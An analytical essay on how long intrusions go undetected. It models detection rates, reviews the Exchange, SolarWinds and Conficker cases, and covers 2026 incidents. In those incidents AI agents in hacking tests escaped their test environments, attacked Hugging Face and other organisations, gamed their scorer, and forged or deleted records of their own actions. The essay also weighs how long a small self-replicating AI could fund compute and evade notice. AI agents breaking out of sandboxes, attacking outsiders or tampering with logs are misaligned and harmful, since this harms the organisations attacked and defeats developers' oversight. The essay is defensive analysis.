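Published campaign durations often measure how long attackers were active, including after discovery, rather than how long they stayed hidden. In *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) collected the durations of 235 campaigns, mostly by state-sponsored groups, and found that about half lasted 137 days or less. They list one Iranian campaign at 1,706 days, counted from its first detection in July 2009 to March 2014.

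### The simplest model

Suppose an intruder has *n* separate footprints, such as intrusions at *n* unconnected companies, and each has the same constant daily detection rate λ. The campaign stays undetected only as long as nobody notices any of them. For small rates, the daily chance of a first detection is therefore about *n*λ, and the mean time to first detection is 1/(*n*λ).

The median dwell time of 122 days for espionage gives λ = ln 2 / 122 = 0.0057, or about 1 in 176 per day. The chance that a single intrusion is still unnoticed after 90 days is

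2^(−90/122) = 0.60.

For ten intrusions, the chance that all are still unnoticed is 0.60 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.006.

| Intrusions | Mean time to first detection | Median time to first detection | Chance that all are unnoticed after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 days | 122 days | 60% |
| 10 | 18 days | 12 days | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1.8 days | 1.2 days | Practically zero |

In the model, a larger campaign is discovered sooner, but the dwell time at each victim is no shorter. If the victims never share what they find, each of the ten intrusions still has a median dwell time of 122 days.

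The constant rate is a simplification. Gardiner and colleagues point out that a victim can notice an intruder at any time after the break-in, that one mistake is enough to expose the intruder, and that defensive tools may improve in the meantime. The rate could therefore rise the longer an intruder stays.

The detection rate also may not grow in proportion to an intrusion's size. *Exploiting Latent Attack Semantics for Intelligent Malware Detection* (2017) tests Shape GD, an experimental detector that combines signals from many machines that are too weak to use individually. It became reliable, with at most 1 percent false alarms, once a phishing attack had infected about 22 machines. For an attack through a website that infected its visitors, it needed about 200, because so many uninfected machines visited websites in the same short period. With a detector like this, an intruder who used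 phishing might be no easier to detect after spreading from 5 machines to 10, but could be exposed by spreading from 15 to 30.

### When the footprints are connected

Learning to recognise one intrusion can expose others, as with BRICKSTORM. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017) describes this pattern at firms that monitor other organisations' networks, where a signature for new malware often leads analysts to several related infections in quick succession.

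If the first discovery exposed all ten intrusions in the example, each would end after a median of 12 days instead of 122. Each added victim would then shorten the intruder's stay at all the others.

Connections can also help the intruder. If ten companies run the same hostile program and no security product recognises it, their chances of detecting it are not independent. An eleventh company with the same products may add almost nothing to the overall chance of detection.

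Differences in skill have a similar effect. Suppose that half of all groups are careless, with a detection rate of 1 in 90 per day for each victim, and half are careful, with a rate of 1 in 500. If every group has one victim, about 60 percent of the intrusions are still hidden after 90 days, just as in the simple model. But if every group has ten victims, the share of campaigns that are still entirely hidden is

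½ × (e^(−10 × 90/90) + e^(−10 × 90/500)) = 8 percent,

instead of 0.6 percent. Almost all of these campaigns belong to careful groups.

The same sorting happens among single intrusions, so those that stay hidden longest are harder to find than the average one. After a year, careful groups account for about 97 percent of the intrusions still hidden. The average detection rate among these has fallen from 0.66 to 0.23 percent per day, although no intruder has become better at hiding.

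### The Exchange attacks

The attacks on Exchange are a useful test because they began with a few chosen victims and then grew enormously. The attackers combined several software flaws to take over email servers without a password.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January | Earliest known attack |
| 5 January | A researcher at DEVCORE, a security testing firm, reports flaws to Microsoft |
| 18 January | Dubex, a Danish security firm, first sees an attack |
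| 27 January | Dubex tells Microsoft |
| 2 February | Volexity, an American security firm, tells Microsoft about attacks |
| About 18 February | Microsoft tells DEVCORE that it plans to release patches on 9 March |
| 27–28 February | Several organisations see widespread scanning for Exchange servers |
| 2 March | Microsoft discloses the flaws and releases patches |

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the dates up to 18 February. DomainTools, which tracks internet domains, gives the dates of the scanning and the disclosure. KrebsOnSecurity's *A Basic Timeline of the Exchange Mass-Hack* (2021) gives the date of the patches.

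Security firms noticed the campaign while it was still small. Volexity's *Operation Exchange Marauder* (2021) reports that the firm saw unusual activity, including large data transfers, on two customers' servers in January. Dubex saw an attack 15 days after the earliest known one. NCSC Ireland's *CVEs*, a government alert, records that Microsoft still described the attacks as "limited and targeted" on 2 March. The public learned of the campaign 58 days after it began. Having few victims did not hide intruders who stole email in bulk from companies with good monitoring.

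Two security firms had reported attacks to Microsoft more than three weeks before the mass scanning, so the dates do not support the idea that the attackers were caught because they expanded. Because Microsoft had also already planned its patches, the expansion could have brought the disclosure forward by a week at most.

Most of the growth came after the disclosure, when other groups began using the flaws. WeLiveSecurity's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* reports webshells, small programs that give an intruder remote control of a server, on more than 5,000 email servers. By 8 March, KrebsOnSecurity put the number of compromised servers in the hundreds of thousands. WeLiveSecurity's figure may be lower because a security company sees only some of the affected servers, but both figures describe an attack far larger than January's.

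Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found that the volume of attacks using a zero-day flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after the flaw was disclosed. Large attacks are therefore often well known because they grew after the flaw became public, rather than because their size led to their discovery.

Publicity also did not end every intrusion, because each victim still had to check and patch its own server. Kaspersky's list of flaws that attackers exploited in its 2025 cases includes all four that Microsoft patched that day.

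### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds campaign reached many organisations and stayed secret much longer. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders breached SolarWinds in September 2019 and practised by adding test code to Orion, its network management software. According to SolarWinds, they first inserted the actual backdoor, SUNBURST, on 20 February 2020.

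From March to June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent altered updates to about 18,000 customers, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. The intruders removed their code from the company's systems in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, when the security firm FireEye told it. That was about 15 months after the break-in and more than eight months after the first altered updates.

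The intruders entered far fewer than 18,000 networks. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that they hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. The company has an interest in a low number, but there are good reasons to expect a large gap. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its controllers. The intruders could also choose their victims, and KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reasoned that they would have had a fairly good idea in March which customers interested them.

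The simple model predicts detection far too early here. If each of 18,000 copies had been as easy to notice as a typical espionage intrusion, the first detection would have taken 14 minutes on average. Even with only 100 copies, it would have taken less than two days.

The copies were harder to notice because most of them did very little. They also arrived in genuine updates from a trusted supplier, so every customer had the same reason not to suspect them. iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* describes how carefully the attackers hid the tool that inserted the backdoor. It also mentions two customer support incidents that SolarWinds identified during its investigation, so there may have been earlier signs that nobody understood at the time.

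NetSec.News reports that FireEye found SUNBURST while investigating a breach of its own network. The time to first detection therefore depended on the most capable victim, not the typical one. If the intruders had avoided security firms, the campaign might have lasted longer with almost as many victims. Adding one security firm to a campaign probably raises the risk of detection more than adding a hundred small businesses.

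The backdoor was hidden in thousands of copies of the same Orion update, so once FireEye understood it, every Orion customer could look for it.

### WannaCry and Conficker

WannaCry, a ransomware worm, began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached hundreds of thousands of computers. Victims noticed it within hours. Its size helped make it world news, but the first victims would have noticed it even if it had spread no further, because it locked their files and displayed a ransom demand.

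Conficker, an earlier Windows worm, is a better guide to how size affects detection when no extortion is involved. Bilge and Dumitras report that it reached about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected. That figure counts computers that received the worm's files, and some of those infections may have failed. Still, it suggests that a program can spread very widely before anyone recognises it, provided that its effects are not obvious to victims.

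### What the available measurements show

Bilge and Dumitras's data on 18 zero-day attacks provide the closest thing to a direct comparison. For each attack, they list when a hostile file first appeared, when the flaw was publicly disclosed and how many computers were reached before disclosure. Grouping the attacks by size gives the following medians.

| Computers reached before disclosure | Attacks | Median time to disclosure | Range |
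|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 182 days | 19 to 498 days |
| 12 to 102 | 7 | 484 days | 171 to 819 days |
| 20,000 or more | 3 | 319 days | 261 to 885 days |

The smallest attacks ended soonest, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Across all 18, the rank correlation between size and duration is about +0.57, where +1 would mean that a larger attack always lasted longer. (The listed dates imply an average duration of 360 days, not the 312 days stated in the paper, so the individual durations may contain errors.)

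This does not show that spreading helps an attack stay hidden. Longer attacks have more time to reach new computers, so they would tend to be larger even if size had no effect on detection. A researcher may also find a flaw independently of any attack, and then the number of victims doesn't affect when it is found. The data do show that attacks can reach tens of thousands of machines and remain unexplained for most of a year.

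Figures on stolen data have the same problem. According to Help Net Security's *Cost of data breaches rises, mega breaches cost up to $350 million*, IBM's 2018 study found that breaches of more than a million records took 365 days to detect and contain, compared with 266 days for smaller ones. A thief who stays longer can take more records. The number of records is also a poor measure of footprint, since a database on one machine can hold millions.

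The comparison has other weaknesses. IBM and Ponemon Institute's *2018 Cost of a Data Breach Study* (2018) included only 11 of these very large breaches. Ten of them came from malicious attacks, compared with 48 percent of the smaller breaches, many of which came from human error or system faults. Malicious breaches in the main sample took an average of 302 days to identify and contain. Smaller breaches with the same mix of causes as the 11 large ones would have averaged about 296 days, so the mix of causes accounts for about 30 of the 99 days' difference.

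A proper study would compare campaigns by the same group, using the same methods, and record how many machines the group controlled on each day until the first detection. The final total would be misleading because a group that stays hidden longer has more time to take over machines. Public incident data rarely allow such a study, since few reports give even an exact discovery time, as Farhang and Grossklags found. The data from Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues include campaign durations and victim countries, so they could support a cruder test. However, the number of countries is an imperfect measure of size, because a campaign in one country may have more victims than a campaign in ten.

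### Other differences between small and large campaigns

Small campaigns often differ from large ones in the intruder's skill and purpose. A spy may choose three ministries and spend months planning how to avoid notice, while a criminal group may attack every server with a known flaw and hope that some victims pay. If the spy stays hidden longer, the reason could be skill, patience or the absence of a ransom demand rather than the small number of victims.

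In Kaspersky's incident response cases for 2025, the duration of attacks closely followed the intruders' behaviour. About 51 percent of the attacks had a median duration of less than a day, and the report describes these intruders as mostly noisy. Another 16 percent had a median of 19 days. The remaining 33 percent had a median of 108 days, but the intruders alternated between active and passive periods, and their active periods were about as long as those in the 19-day group. They may therefore have been inactive for much of the extra time.

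A small attack can also be very short. The shortest campaign that Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues recorded had a single main target, the French broadcaster TV5Monde, and lasted one day in April 2015. It couldn't stay hidden because it shut the network down.

Mass campaigns reach many small organisations that have nobody to read their logs, so the typical victim may take a long time to notice. But they are also more likely to reach at least one organisation that watches closely. A large campaign can therefore be discovered early even if dwell times at most of its victims are long.

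Discovered cases may also understate how much longer small intrusions stay hidden. If a careful group has a detection rate of 1 in 500 per day for each victim, 23 percent of its single-victim intrusions would still be hidden after two years. A campaign with ten such victims would have less than a one in a million chance of staying entirely hidden that long. Investigators would therefore know about nearly all of the larger campaigns, but their data would leave out the small intrusions that had stayed hidden longest.

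## How long did AI agents' unauthorized intrusions go unnoticed in 2026?

In the largest known case, about 700 AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion after about two days, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise the attackers as its own agents. Anthropic, another AI developer, took roughly three to eight months to find some much smaller intrusions by its models. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or browser. Most of these agents were taking tests of their hacking ability in environments that should have kept them off the internet.

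### The known cases

The victim may notice an intruder in its network, and the developer may notice that its agents have entered systems without authorisation. The table lists the date each one noticed separately, with dashes for missing dates.

| Case | Start | Victim noticed | Developer noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | – | August | By 10 September |
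| Anthropic, first three cases | April (earliest) | – | Late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents' first writes to Hugging Face | 26 May | – | By 26 August | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents on Australian government websites | June | – | – | By 16 November |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of an OpenAI server | 26 June | 5 July | 5 July | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | About 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
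| Meta | – | – | – | August |

Most of the dates for OpenAI's agents come from the company's technical report of 26 August. The Australian case comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. No court has tested that claim. The case has no usable dwell time because it lacks a date of discovery.

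Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta's model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Irregular, a firm that tests models for Meta, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Google has also acknowledged an incident, which it traced to a test environment left connected to the internet.

### Two days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The company later published a detailed timeline, which noze summarizes in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to that summary, the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data to 04:38 UTC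 on Saturday 11 July. If "this week" began on Monday, Hugging Face noticed the agents between 43 and 58 hours after that leak.

The timeline starts earlier, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while the agents were still getting out of OpenAI's test environment. Counting from then gives four and a half days instead of about two. The agents also took over a third party's application on 9 July and used it as a base. OpenAI dates their first commands there to 08:30, and noze to 04:01. The difference hardly matters here, but it shows that two investigations with detailed logs can still date the same intrusion differently.

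The agents left many traces. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, or more than five a minute. Several of its security systems produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, nobody combined them or raised their priority in time, although Hugging Face says an AI-assisted system that correlates such signals eventually detected the attack. The weekend may have added to the delay, since the company promised afterwards that serious alerts would reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

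Two days is short compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days, but the agents worked much faster than human intruders usually do. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Mandiant's red teams take five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. By the early hours of 13 July, the agents were downloading Hugging Face's private source code.

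### Nine days at OpenAI

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found the answer while investigating a different attack. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems during a later test. OpenAI's staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials. It had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

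OpenAI therefore found the link nine days after the break-in, partly by luck. If the later agents had not misbehaved, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate that day. Hugging Face might still have eventually traced the server to OpenAI by its name.

OpenAI had seen related behaviour much earlier. Since 12 May, agents had been leaving notes for one another on an internal server that was supposed only to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders to another alert linked the board to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes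 from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

The message board went unnoticed for 14 days if we count until the internal team saw it, 46 if we count until responders described it, and 69 if we count until OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents also gained administrator control of the software server on 26 June. The alert of 27 June concerned a network scan, and OpenAI did not recognise the takeover until 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable. The dwell time inside the developer's own research environment was therefore nine days.

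Agents sometimes kept running for hours after they were detected. On 19 July, responders began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert, and by then the agents had gained full control of another machine. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a similar delay on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. California alleges that OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent was using an outside chatbot, but that the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

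### Months at Anthropic

Anthropic found its first three cases by auditing its hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. A handful of the 141,006 test runs had reached the internet by mistake, and the model had mistaken real organisations for part of the test and attacked them. It stole credentials and a database from one organisation, and used malware to steal credentials from another.

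The earliest of these breaches dates from April, and Anthropic found it between 82 and 120 days later, depending on the exact dates. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told the reporters that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them".

Even that search missed a case. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each model did, and that the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic's staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The runs included a January incident involving the model Claude Opus 4.6, so that incident had gone unnoticed for 182 to 242 days. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster,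 2026) reported the disclosure on 10 September.

A test run normally ends when the model finishes or runs out of time, and after that only traces remain, so these long intervals do not mean that a model was active in someone's network for months. If dwell time ends when the intruder leaves, as in Barracuda's definition, it might be only hours or days in these cases.

The two cases do give a rough limit on how well Anthropic's ordinary checks worked. Suppose that those checks had a constant detection rate λ, the same for each intrusion. They failed for at least 182 days in the January case and at least 82 in the April case, or 264 days in total. The probability of that is e^(−264λ), which drops below 5 percent when λ is higher than

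ln 20 / 264 = 0.0113, or about 1 in 88 per day.

The mean time to discovery without a special search was therefore probably longer than 88 days, and the data give no upper limit. This estimate assumes these two cases are typical. An intrusion that Anthropic had stopped on its first day might never have become public, so slow discoveries may be over-represented.

### Did the smaller intrusions last longer?

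| Case | Scale | Start to developer's notice | Start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents | 9 days | 5 days |
| Takeover of OpenAI's server | Agents in one hacking test | 9 days | At most 61 days |
| First writes to Hugging Face | A few accounts | At most 92 days | At most 92 days |
| Anthropic, April | Part of a handful of test runs | 12 to 17 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |
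| Anthropic, January | One hacking test | 6 to 8 months | 7 to 8 months |

The developers took longer to notice the small intrusions. Anthropic took at least nine times as long to notice its April case as OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face attack, and at least twenty times as long to notice its January case. The simple model of intrusion size predicts this pattern, but the comparison is too confounded to test the model.

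The biggest problem is that the large attack led to the discovery of the small ones. Anthropic began its audit because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the time the April breach went unnoticed mostly reflects how long before July it happened. Anthropic might have found the same breach within weeks if OpenAI's agents had attacked in May, and might still not have found it if they had never attacked.

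The intrusions differed in noise as well as size. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. One careless agent could have made as many requests from a single machine, and Hugging Face would presumably have noticed it about as quickly. All 700 attacked the same victim, so we can learn little from the case about an intruder who spreads across many organisations.

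Comparing incidents from a single developer would be fairer, and OpenAI's agents allow a limited comparison. On 26 May, during unrelated work, some of them used credentials they had found on the internet to create a data repository and small web applications on Hugging Face. OpenAI calls one of these writes the earliest confirmed file that its agents placed on an outside platform. Its report contains no sign that Hugging Face noticed at the time. However, OpenAI does not say when it discovered the episode, so the 92 days in the table are only an upper limit. By contrast, OpenAI allegedly noticed the single agent of 20 September within minutes, but by then it was watching much more closely.

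Outsiders have found some minor incidents without the developer's help. ITPro, citing Reuters, reports that six independent investigators discovered OpenAI's agents leaving messages on ten more websites, including a teacher's chemistry site and the personal sites of Polish technology workers. The messages looked more like spam than break-ins, and the agents had not broken into the sites. Anyone could read the messages, but the investigators reported them only after the attack on Hugging Face became news.

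The public cases are also a small and uneven sample. California says in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the total also exceeds what outside researchers had found. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. A developer can lose control of an agent without the agent breaking in anywhere, so these incidents were not necessarily all intrusions.

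Other counts use even broader categories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents at several developers, including some that involved only faked results. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide. Mandiant's scheme would count these as external notifications for any organisation that had not already noticed an intrusion. Only a handful of these cases have published dates for both start and discovery.

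### What the agents were trying to do

None of the agents in these accounts was trying to stay in a victim's network for months. METR found that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had received impossible tasks. Unlike spies, these agents had little to lose if they were discovered after their test ended.

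The agents did hide some things. METR reports that they studied how to forge or delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained small successful forgeries. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them. Hugging Face also had to separate decoy activity from real damage, and noze reports that the agents encoded much of what they sent. But the agents also staged their commands and stolen data on public websites, where a patient spy would not want to leave them.

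The tests also limited how long the agents could stay. According to METR, activity peaked on 11 July, many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish, and the message board had gone fairly quiet by the end of 13 July. Even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing that Monday, the intruders might soon have been gone. The attack could hardly have lasted a week, so its two-day dwell time is weak evidence about how quickly the company would have found a persistent intruder.

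### The developers' logs

Unlike investigators of ordinary intrusions, the AI developers had records of what the intruders did. Anthropic could identify its January case in August because it still had the transcripts. A victim that kept logs for 90 days would have lost most of its evidence by May.

These records also show what an intruder wrote while working out its next step. METR received about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning, as well as the messages from the board, which allowed it to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. It could not have determined this from Hugging Face's own logs. OpenAI could date its agents' first write to an outside platform to the minute, three months later.

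OpenAI had records of the July attack from the moment it began, but recognised it only when its own systems raised an unrelated alarm. One reason discovery was slow is the volume of data. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes and expects to need months. Anthropic and METR both used AI agents to search their much smaller collections, but Anthropic's agent missed a case, and METR describes its own as often unreliable. METR also warns that its data lacked a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

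Hugging Face worked out much of what the attacker did without OpenAI's records. Its notice of 16 July already drew on a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to its later timeline, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed the actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation. Those logs showed what the agents did, but the company could not tell which model had done it.

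In Anthropic's four cases, the developer's records revealed the intrusions, and there is no public sign that the victims had noticed anything. Nobody would hold such records for an AI system running on its own.

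## How long could a small autonomous AI go unnoticed?

A small autonomous AI might go unnoticed for months on other people's machines, and perhaps longer on servers it rented. Nobody has a real case to check this against. Here, an autonomous AI means one that keeps itself running and acts without the permission or control of its developer or anyone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't qualify, because OpenAI supplied the computing power they ran on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (August 2026) reports no confirmed incident outside controlled research in which an AI agent avoided shutdown or copied itself to another machine. This is only weak evidence that no such AI exists, because one that had hidden successfully would not be a confirmed incident.

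Any estimate therefore has to start from human intruders. Patient ones have stayed in networks for months or years while using few machines and accounts, making few payments and generating little traffic. If an AI's footprint were as small, defenders should take about as long to notice it. That inference could fail if an AI can't keep its footprint that small, or if it makes a revealing mistake sooner than a skilled spy would. It could also fail because the people who notice spies may not be in a position to notice an AI.

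### What an AI needs to keep running

Spies make their decisions outside the victim's network. The BRICKSTORM backdoor can sit idle on a network appliance for months because it is only a small program waiting for instructions. An autonomous AI, by contrast, has to run a model somewhere, which takes powerful hardware that somebody has to pay for.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. The largest model copied takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100 GPUs, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. (GPUs are the processors that run most AI models.) Two smaller models each ran on a single A100, an older GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At those rates, a year of continuous running would cost about $9,000 to $18,000 for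 a smaller model and $44,000 to $70,000 for the largest.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine whether an AI system could earn that money itself. Their condition is that

expected revenue ≥ cost of the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

They found little evidence that agents can meet it for long. They cite a 2.5 percent success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that imitates real freelance projects, although newer models would probably do better. They also cite a developer's claim that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Renting one A100 for a week costs $168 to $336, so that income would barely have covered the cheapest hardware.

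An AI could also rent computing with money it already had. At $1.50 an hour, $10,000 from a theft, or from the person who launched it, would pay for one A100 for about nine months. The money would last longer if the AI ran for only an hour a day. But something, such as a scheduled task, would have to restart it each time, and investigators look for scheduled tasks.

The amount of traffic depends on where the model runs. Air and colleagues note that a copy running on its own machine needs nothing from outside once the transfer is complete, so it would produce traffic only when it acted or copied itself. An AI that bought access to a model from an AI company would not need its own GPU, but it would send all its work through the servers of that company, which could examine it.

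### What tests of self-replication say about hiding

According to Air and colleagues, METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Later tests have measured how well models acquire resources and copy themselves, but not how long a copy would go unnoticed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to replicate. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent. Models were best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to keep access to them, and keeping access is the skill that matters most for a long stay.

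The institute adds that a real attempt would require an AI to complete several actions in sequence without being detected, but RepliBench scores the skills separately. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when one success in ten attempts was enough. That measure is generous for this purpose, because each failed attempt in a real network could leave a trace.

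Air's team had models carry out the steps in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a working copy of another company's model in 81 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. The highest success rate for a model copying itself was 33 percent, and in one demonstration that model spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. But each server had a single easy flaw, and the prompt named the target. The servers also had no intrusion detection, so the results are informative about copying but provide almost no evidence of how well a model could hide.

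The researchers list signs that could expose such an AI, including large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning, but they expect detection to be hard in practice, partly because AI companies do many of the same things every day. They also point out that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas Mandiant's median dwell time was ten days. That comparison is a poor guide to a small AI, because a population that doubled every hour would pass 1,000 copies in ten hours and no longer be small or quiet.

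In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own long enough for a loss of control, because they lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles. It also noted that researchers had seen persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts to shut them down, only in certain laboratory settings. Such judgements become outdated quickly because agents are improving fast. The report estimated that the length of tasks they can complete was doubling every seven months, and three months later Air and colleagues cited a figure of roughly four months.

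### Which human intruders are most similar?

Each type of human intruder resembles a small AI in some ways and differs in others.

| Reference class | Time until discovery | Similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Median of 5 to 9 days since 2020 | Needs money | Attackers often announce themselves |
| North Korean IT workers | Median of 122 days in 2025 | Earn income under a false identity | A real person can attend an interview |
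| Espionage | Median of 122 days in 2025 | Makes no demands | A state usually pays the costs |
| BRICKSTORM intrusions | Mean of 393 days | Small footprint on unmonitored devices | The devices are unlikely to run a large model |
| Coin mining on stolen computers | No median found | Needs computing power all the time | Miners often take as much as they can |
| Customers of server companies | No figures | Rent machines openly | No intrusion to detect |

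The comparison with IT workers fits freelance jobs better than employment. An employer expects to see the worker's face, but someone who buys a piece of code through a website may never speak to the seller, so an AI could avoid many of the contacts that expose human impostors. A client might still realise that an AI had done the work, but many human freelancers use AI, so the client would have little reason to think that nobody controlled it.

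The BRICKSTORM comparison has an obvious problem, which is that a router cannot run a model that needs a data-centre GPU. An AI could get around this by leaving a small program on the router and running its model elsewhere. Mandiant has already seen criminals use malware that queries a language model while it runs. But an AI that worked this way could be detected either on the router or where its model runs, and the 393-day average covers only the router.

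### Stolen computing power

Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines are the closest match for an AI that steals the computing power it runs on. A search found no published median for how long victims take to notice them, only individual cases.

The victim with the most precise dates is an unnamed US federal agency. Nextgov's *Iranian Hackers Compromised a Federal Agency’s Network, CISA and FBI Say* (2022) reports that intruders working for Iran entered as early as February 2022. CISA detected them in April through a system that monitors federal civilian networks. Fox Business' *Iranian-backed hackers compromise federal government network to mine cryptocurrency* gives the same months. If the intrusion began in February, it went unnoticed for between 32 and 88 days. The intruders stole credentials as well as mining cryptocurrency, so something other than the mining may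 have exposed them.

Some mining campaigns have lasted much longer. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a group that took over machines running Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers. Their company, the security firm Oligo, identified the campaign in early November 2025, but it may have begun about 14 months earlier, in September 2024. The group limited its processor use to about 60 percent and hid its GPU use from Ray's own monitoring. Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS's Hidden Threat* describes another campaign, whose operators created their first account in May 2022 and were still publishing mining software in March 2023. Neither source gives the time a typical victim took to notice.

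Victims' bills are a good reason to expect quick discovery. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure*, one group mined about $8,100 in cryptocurrency and cost its victims more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar it earned. A miner therefore has to use a great deal of computing power to make a modest profit. The article quotes Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols, who reported those figures, as saying one attack can add hundreds of thousands of dollars to a victim's costs within days.

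A small AI would add far less to the victim's bill, because it would use the computing power itself instead of converting it into money. Running one A100 all month would cost the victim about $730 to $1,460 at the prices Air and colleagues give, and up to $2,900 at those Lumelsky and Elbaz quote. If the victim already spent $100,000 a month on cloud services, its bill would rise by about 1 to 3 percent. An accountant could easily miss that, although the team that normally used the GPU might notice sooner.

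Other criminals could also take a hijacked machine from an AI before the owner noticed either of them. The ShadowRay group's software searched for rival miners and shut them down, and it treated heavy processor use as a sign of one.

### An AI that rents its own servers

An AI that rents a server is a customer of the provider, so security staff have no intrusion to find, and dwell times for network intruders may not apply to it. Many ordinary customers also run models on rented GPUs.

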